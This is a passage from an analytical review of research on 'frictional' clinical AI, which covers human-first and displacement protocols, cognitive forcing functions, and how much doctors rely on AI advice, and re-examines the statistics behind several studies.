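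To test the second half of the law, Cabitza and colleagues compared the five weaker radiologists with the five stronger ones. Weaker readers using the majority vote reached 87.0%, while stronger readers reached 85.3% under a protocol that called for another reading only when the first reader saw an abnormality. When both groups used the majority vote, the stronger readers were ahead, at 88.2%. A better process therefore made up for weaker readers in this simulation. But the radiologists neither saw the AI's answers nor discussed the scans, and the AI's vote counted as much as a radiologist's, which treats the AI more as an equal than as a peripheral aid. The researchers describe the "law" as a pair of conjectures rather than a general principle.

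*AutoAnalysis* gives broader support to the idea that process matters. Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI had different subtasks, but this comparison also cannot establish the cause.

### Robots that make mistakes

Cabitza and Natali also report that teams with bots that made occasional mistakes, and admitted them, consistently did better than teams with supposedly flawless bots. They attribute this finding to a 2019 book by the sociologist Nicholas Christakis. His magazine article *How AI Will Rewire Us* (Christakis, 2019) describes two separate experiments, which Cabitza and Natali appear to have merged.

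*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 51 groups of three people built virtual railways with a small humanoid robot. In some groups the robot admitted its mistakes, told jokes and shared personal stories. In others it made neutral remarks or stayed silent. People whose robot admitted mistakes talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds in the neutral groups. But the researchers made every player, including the robot, fail twice in all the groups, so the experiment did not compare a fallible robot with a flawless one. The published results cover conversation, not success at the task, although Christakis writes that the robot helped groups "perform better".

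The other experiment did measure performance. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed people in networks of 20, where everyone had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. Some networks included three bots that admitted nothing, and in the main experiment the players did not know about them. Shirado and Christakis tested nine combinations of randomness and position. Only networks with bots in central positions that chose at random 10% of the time did better than the all-human groups, cutting the median time to a solution from 232 to 103 seconds. Random moves helped because players could get stuck when each had made the best choice available locally, which is a different problem from a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

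The railway experiment supports the hope that a machine can get people talking to one another, but the robot did so by acting as a teammate with feelings. In the same paper, Cabitza and Natali warn developers against simulated emotions, because people may trust a machine even more if it seems to regret its mistakes.

### Making people think first

The most relevant evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick judgements and push people to think analytically. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants, recruited online, had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

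Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it. The last design is a human-first protocol, very similar to the second opinion that Cabitza and Natali recommend. Another condition had no AI. The table gives the percentage of answers that identified the right ingredient.

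| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% without them. But they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs, including deciding first and waiting, did not differ significantly from one another.

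In the conference version, Cabitza and Natali cite this experiment for the claim that forcing reduces over-reliance and improves performance, but the experiment supports only the reduction in over-reliance. Overall performance was practically the same with and without forcing, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that when it was right, people answered roughly 67% of questions correctly with forcing and 72% without. With forcing, people rejected more bad advice but also used less good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) highlights the same trade-off.

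Forcing also does not always reduce errors from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

### The cost of friction

Friction takes time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and waits 30 seconds for each suggestion loses 50 minutes. Users may also dislike the system or find ways around it. Participants in the food experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Across all participants, the differences in liking and trust were small and not statistically significant, but they were significant among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from forcing.

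Cabitza and Natali accept that friction could make a system seem less usable and so reduce its adoption, and they call for a balance between protocols that make people think and protocols that professionals will use. They would still put the quality of decisions ahead of efficiency and comfort. That priority justifies friction only if friction improves decisions, and in the food experiment it did not do so overall. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the system apply forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to help, which would require a reliable way to predict those cases.

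Whether a system should ever withhold a correct answer has to be judged over many cases, because nobody knows at the time which answers are correct. Suppose a cautious system abstains on 100 x-rays, and its answers would have been right on 60. If the doctor alone is right on 70, abstaining prevents errors that a doctor who deferred to the system would have made. If the doctor alone is right on only 50, abstaining could mean ten fewer correct diagnoses. The threshold for abstaining should therefore depend on how well people do on the same difficult cases. Cabitza and Natali partly allow for this by letting the threshold vary with the user's expertise.

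The better the AI is compared with its users, the harder it is to justify withholding its answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that humans and AI together outperformed humans alone when humans were the more accurate of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. When the AI is more accurate, a design that makes people rely on it less may increase those losses.

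A human-first protocol is easier to defend because it only delays the answer. Where a few minutes do no harm, the patient can benefit from both judgements before treatment, although the doctor may cling to their own. Withholding the answer for good, to keep the doctor in practice, would put today's patient at risk for the sake of later ones. Justifying that would require evidence that the practice preserves skill, which neither the food experiment nor the knee simulation measured. The comparison with the breath-test lock also fails here, because the lock stops a drunk driver from doing something dangerous, while hiding a diagnosis may deprive the doctor of information they need.

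## Later clinical tests and the response of other researchers

Between 2024 and 2026, Cabitza's group tested parts of the 2022 proposal on doctors by withholding the machine's answer and by changing when the doctors saw it during their decision.

### Support without a recommendation

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that combined two of the 2022 requirements, adjunct and analogical. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors (ten spine specialists and six residents) judged whether each of 18 spine x-rays showed a fracture. After recording an answer, they saw three similar past x-rays with confirmed diagnoses, two that matched their answer and one that contradicted it. They then gave a final answer. The system never gave a diagnosis or a probability for the new x-ray.

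Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, or from 227 to 233 correct answers out of 288. The doctors changed their minds only 16 times, correcting 11 errors and introducing 5. The reported p-value of .53 comes from treating the answers before and after as separate samples. Because the same doctors judged the same x-rays twice, a better test compares the 11 corrections with the 5 new errors. This gives a p-value of about .21, so the gain could still easily be chance. The researchers estimated that a study would need about 6,000 decisions to detect an effect this small.

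Doctors' confidence rose about twice as often as it fell (p = .0014), which the researchers count as a benefit. But accuracy barely changed, and two of the three examples always agreed with the doctor's first answer, so the added confidence is less reassuring. The examples could also mislead. For one fracture that hardly showed on the x-ray, the program retrieved similar x-rays from patients with no fracture. The study had no group that received ordinary AI advice and none that looked at the x-rays a second time without help, so it cannot show what was lost by withholding the advice or how much the examples helped.

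Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested "Judicial AI", which presents the evidence for opposing diagnoses. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists judged 18 difficult x-rays, first unaided and then with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model associates with a diagnosis. Experienced users improved on complex cases (p = .045), but this subgroup result is close to the significance threshold and comes from a small exploratory study, so it needs repeating. Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because they had too much to take in. The reported overall increase in accuracy is 0.24, which would be very large if it means 24 percentage points. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, present the approach as a way to preserve clinicians' agency.

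Experience mattered in the similar-cases study too. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the residents did, although the residents rated the examples as more useful. The residents started ahead (83% against 76%), so they had less room to improve. Still, if the pattern holds, this kind of support is least helpful to doctors who are still learning, and they are the most exposed to deskilling.

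People may be able to keep their skills even when the AI shows them its answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people. Some saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. They became better at deciding on their own than people who saw only a justification of the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

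Some clinicians also want a recommendation. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns medical emergencies, one participant said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Participants worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially one the hospital stored in the patient's record. An emergency leaves little time to weigh opposing evidence, so the case for Judicial AI is stronger where a doctor has time to study an image.

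### Five places for the AI

In November 2025, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues published *Five Degrees of Separation*, a broader comparison of five collaboration protocols. These range from doctors working without AI to the AI deciding alone. With ordinary advice, the doctor sees the AI's answer alongside the case. The study also includes the human-first protocol, under the name "inhibition".

In the fifth protocol, displacement, no doctor sees the AI's answer. If the first doctor and the AI disagree, a second doctor who knows neither answer settles the case, as in the 2021 simulation with knee scans.

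The data came from online questionnaires about real past cases. Fourteen radiologists read knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals read ECGs, 16 orthopaedists read spine x-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged short endoscopy videos. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Protocol | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | .76 | .54 | .79 | .77 |
| Ordinary advice | .84 | .82 | not tested | not tested |
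| Human-first | .77 | .66 | .88 | .80 |
| Displacement | .87 | .63 | .89 | .85 |
| AI alone | .80 | .70 | .78 | .82 |

Displacement did best in three of the four settings, though its lead over the human-first protocol on x-rays was not significant. According to the text, the protocols combining humans and AI always beat both humans alone and AI alone, but the table supports this only for humans alone. Human-first decisions were less accurate than the AI alone for MRI, ECG and endoscopy, and displacement was less accurate than the AI alone for ECG. In each setting, at least one combination did beat the AI.

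The most important comparison for the 2022 proposal is between the human-first protocol and ordinary advice. Only the MRI and ECG studies tested both, and accuracy was higher with ordinary advice, by 7 and 16 points respectively. Recording a decision first is the main example of adjunct AI, so these results count against the proposal, at least for immediate accuracy.

### Why displacement worked for MRI but not for ECG

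A short calculation explains most of the displacement results. Let H be the probability that a doctor is right and A the probability that the AI is right, and suppose that they make their errors independently. The final decision is correct in three situations:

- The first doctor and the AI are both right, with probability H·A.
- The first doctor is wrong, the AI is right and the second doctor is right, with probability (1−H)·A·H.
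- The first doctor is right, the AI is wrong and the second doctor is right, with probability H·(1−A)·H.

The accuracy of displacement is H·A + (1−H)·A·H + H·(1−A)·H. For MRI, H is .76 and A is .80, which gives .608 + .146 + .116 = .87, the same as the observed figure. For ECG, H is .54 and A is .70, which gives .378 + .174 + .087 = .64, close to the observed .63. The formula overestimates accuracy for endoscopy (about .88 against an observed .85), just as the assumption of independent errors did for the 2021 simulation.

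The sum simplifies to H² + 2H(1−H)·A. The decision is right if both doctors would be right, or if only one would be and the AI is right too. Displacement therefore beats a single doctor whenever the AI is right more than half the time, but it beats the AI alone only while A is below H²/(H² + (1−H)²). For the MRI readers that limit is .91, so their help would have improved the results of even a much better AI. For the ECG readers it is only .58. Their AI was already well above that, and calling in a second reader who was right little more than half the time made the result worse.

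The formula does not explain why ordinary advice did so well for ECG. Doctors alone were right 54% of the time and the AI 70% of the time, but together they reached 82%. Cabitza and colleagues note that many of these participants had relatively little expertise. A diagnosis may also be easier to check against a tracing than to find unaided. Or the group who received ordinary advice may simply have been better readers. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, but they measured unaided accuracy only in the human-first group.

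### What the comparison leaves out

The researchers simulated the displacement protocol by drawing pairs of doctors at random and combining their recorded first answers with the AI's. In a real hospital, the second doctor would know that a request for a reading meant the AI and a colleague had disagreed, and might read the case differently. The confidence intervals for displacement also make the differences look more certain than they are, because running more simulations narrows the intervals without adding any doctors or scans.

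Displacement also requires more people. The AI and the first radiologist disagreed on 32% of the MRI scans, so 100 scans would take about 132 readings by radiologists. As in the 2021 simulation, most of the improvement comes from majority voting. The formula would still give .85 with a third radiologist in place of the AI. The AI mainly supplies one of the three votes without another radiologist having to read the scan. The x-ray and endoscopy tests had no ordinary-advice group, so they don't show whether displacement would beat the usual way of using AI.

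Cabitza and colleagues link displacement to Malone's idea of putting computers in the group. Displacement does remove the AI oracle from the doctor's screen. But, as in the 2021 simulation, the doctors never discuss a case and the AI has an equal vote, so they are a group only in the sense that their votes are combined.

### Doctors who keep their first answer

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, looked more closely at the human-first protocol. They analysed seven clinical datasets, including data from the settings above, and found that the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first answers and the AI in only three of them. The last two columns below, calculated from their published counts, show what doctors did when they disagreed with the AI.

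| Dataset | First answer | AI | Final answer | Wrong doctors who rejected a correct AI | Right doctors who gave in to a wrong AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI | .76 | .80 | .77 | 84% | 9% |
| ECG | .59 | .70 | .66 | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | .73 | .83 | .78 | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | .78 | .81 | .80 | 66% | 15% |
| Spine x-ray | .79 | .78 | .88 | 19% | 10% |
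| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | .83 | .80 | .84 | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | .77 | .73 | .80 | 23% | 36% |

The protocol protected doctors from bad advice. In six of the seven datasets, doctors who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer less than a quarter of the time. But doctors also tended to keep an answer they had committed to when it was wrong. In five of the datasets, most doctors who were initially wrong rejected the AI's correction.

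Campagner and colleagues derive a condition for doctors and AI together to be more accurate than either alone. If the AI is more accurate than the doctors, and doctors never abandon an answer on which both agree, then doctors who overrule the AI must be right more often than wrong. The MRI readers did not meet this condition, because they overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times.

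In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and in all three successes it was slightly less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in the four failures overrode the AI too often and would have done better to defer to it more. Adding friction to make them more sceptical would probably have made this worse. Training users to recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, which the researchers also suggest, is a better remedy.

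The x-ray result is the most encouraging, but it may not be independent of the similar-cases study. Doctors gave 227 correct first answers out of 288 in both studies, which probably share the same first readings. (Campagner and colleagues describe seven doctors and 12 images, which could not produce 288 answers.) If the readings are the same, AI support raised accuracy from 79% to 88%, while similar cases without a recommendation raised it only to 81%.

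### Back to the group

Doctors could not discuss cases together in any of these clinical studies, although such discussion was central to the 2021 argument. In 2024, Natali, Cabitza and two colleagues studied discussion with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. Everyone first answered alone. Some students then worked by themselves with a simulated AI that was right 68% of the time, and others worked with it in groups of four.

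Students working alone with the AI had a final score of 69%. Groups that consulted the AI before their discussion scored 79%, and groups that held their discussion first scored 75%. Groups were significantly less likely than individuals to follow wrong advice. This is a fairer comparison than the geography quiz because everyone had the same AI, but there were only a few groups, and the groups' scores were not significantly better than the AI's.

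The experiment is also relevant to the 2021 suggestion that discussion matters more than computer support. In the groups that talked first, discussion raised accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and consulting the AI then raised it to 75%. The AI therefore improved accuracy more than discussion did, at least on puzzles with one correct answer.

### Frictional AI and the outside response

Within Cabitza's group, the 2022 proposal has lasted better than the Knowledge Artifact. In the similar-cases paper, Cabitza and colleagues made "adjunct" one of four classes of frictional AI, alongside judicial systems, cautious systems (which merge the 2022 requirements of caution and vagueness) and comparative systems (formerly the analogical requirement). All four can serve one doctor working alone, so the emphasis on groups has weakened.

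In 2025 Cabitza, Natali, Francesco Varanini and David Gunkel coined "cybork" for the coordinated activity of people and technologies, and argued that intelligence emerges from that activity. They again drew on Nonaka's Ba. The similar-cases paper cites both earlier papers, but it uses the 2021 one only briefly, on programmed inefficiency and the tendency to see AI as an agent. The five-protocol comparison and the seven-dataset analysis cite neither paper.

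Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that many designs for clinical AI, including those that offer a second opinion, tend to disappoint outside the laboratory. They are not replying to Cabitza, and do not cite the 2021 or 2022 paper, but their objection applies directly to adjunct AI. A second opinion that arrives after a doctor has entered an order may be superfluous, because a doctor on a busy ward has already made the decision and has another patient waiting, while a doctor in an experiment has to look at it.

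Sivaraman and colleagues also object to how researchers measure success. Most experiments measure whether a clinician accepts or rejects the AI's answer to a narrow question. In practice, clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or order another test because the AI raised a doubt. A wrong diagnosis from the AI could then still lead to better care, but researchers would record it only as misleading advice. Clinicians may also use the tool in unplanned ways, such as to explain a decision to a patient.

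This criticism applies to nearly all the clinical results above, which come from questionnaires with one right answer per image. It could support the 2021 paper, in which Cabitza, Campagner and Simone also wanted to evaluate the whole task and took appropriation seriously. Sivaraman and colleagues even suggest studying how AI affects communication within care teams. Their position paper reports no new experiment and draws partly on their earlier intensive care study, in which AI treatment recommendations largely failed to match what clinicians expected. It gives good reason to doubt that laboratory gains will carry over to hospitals, but it does not show that a tool built for group discussion would do any better there.
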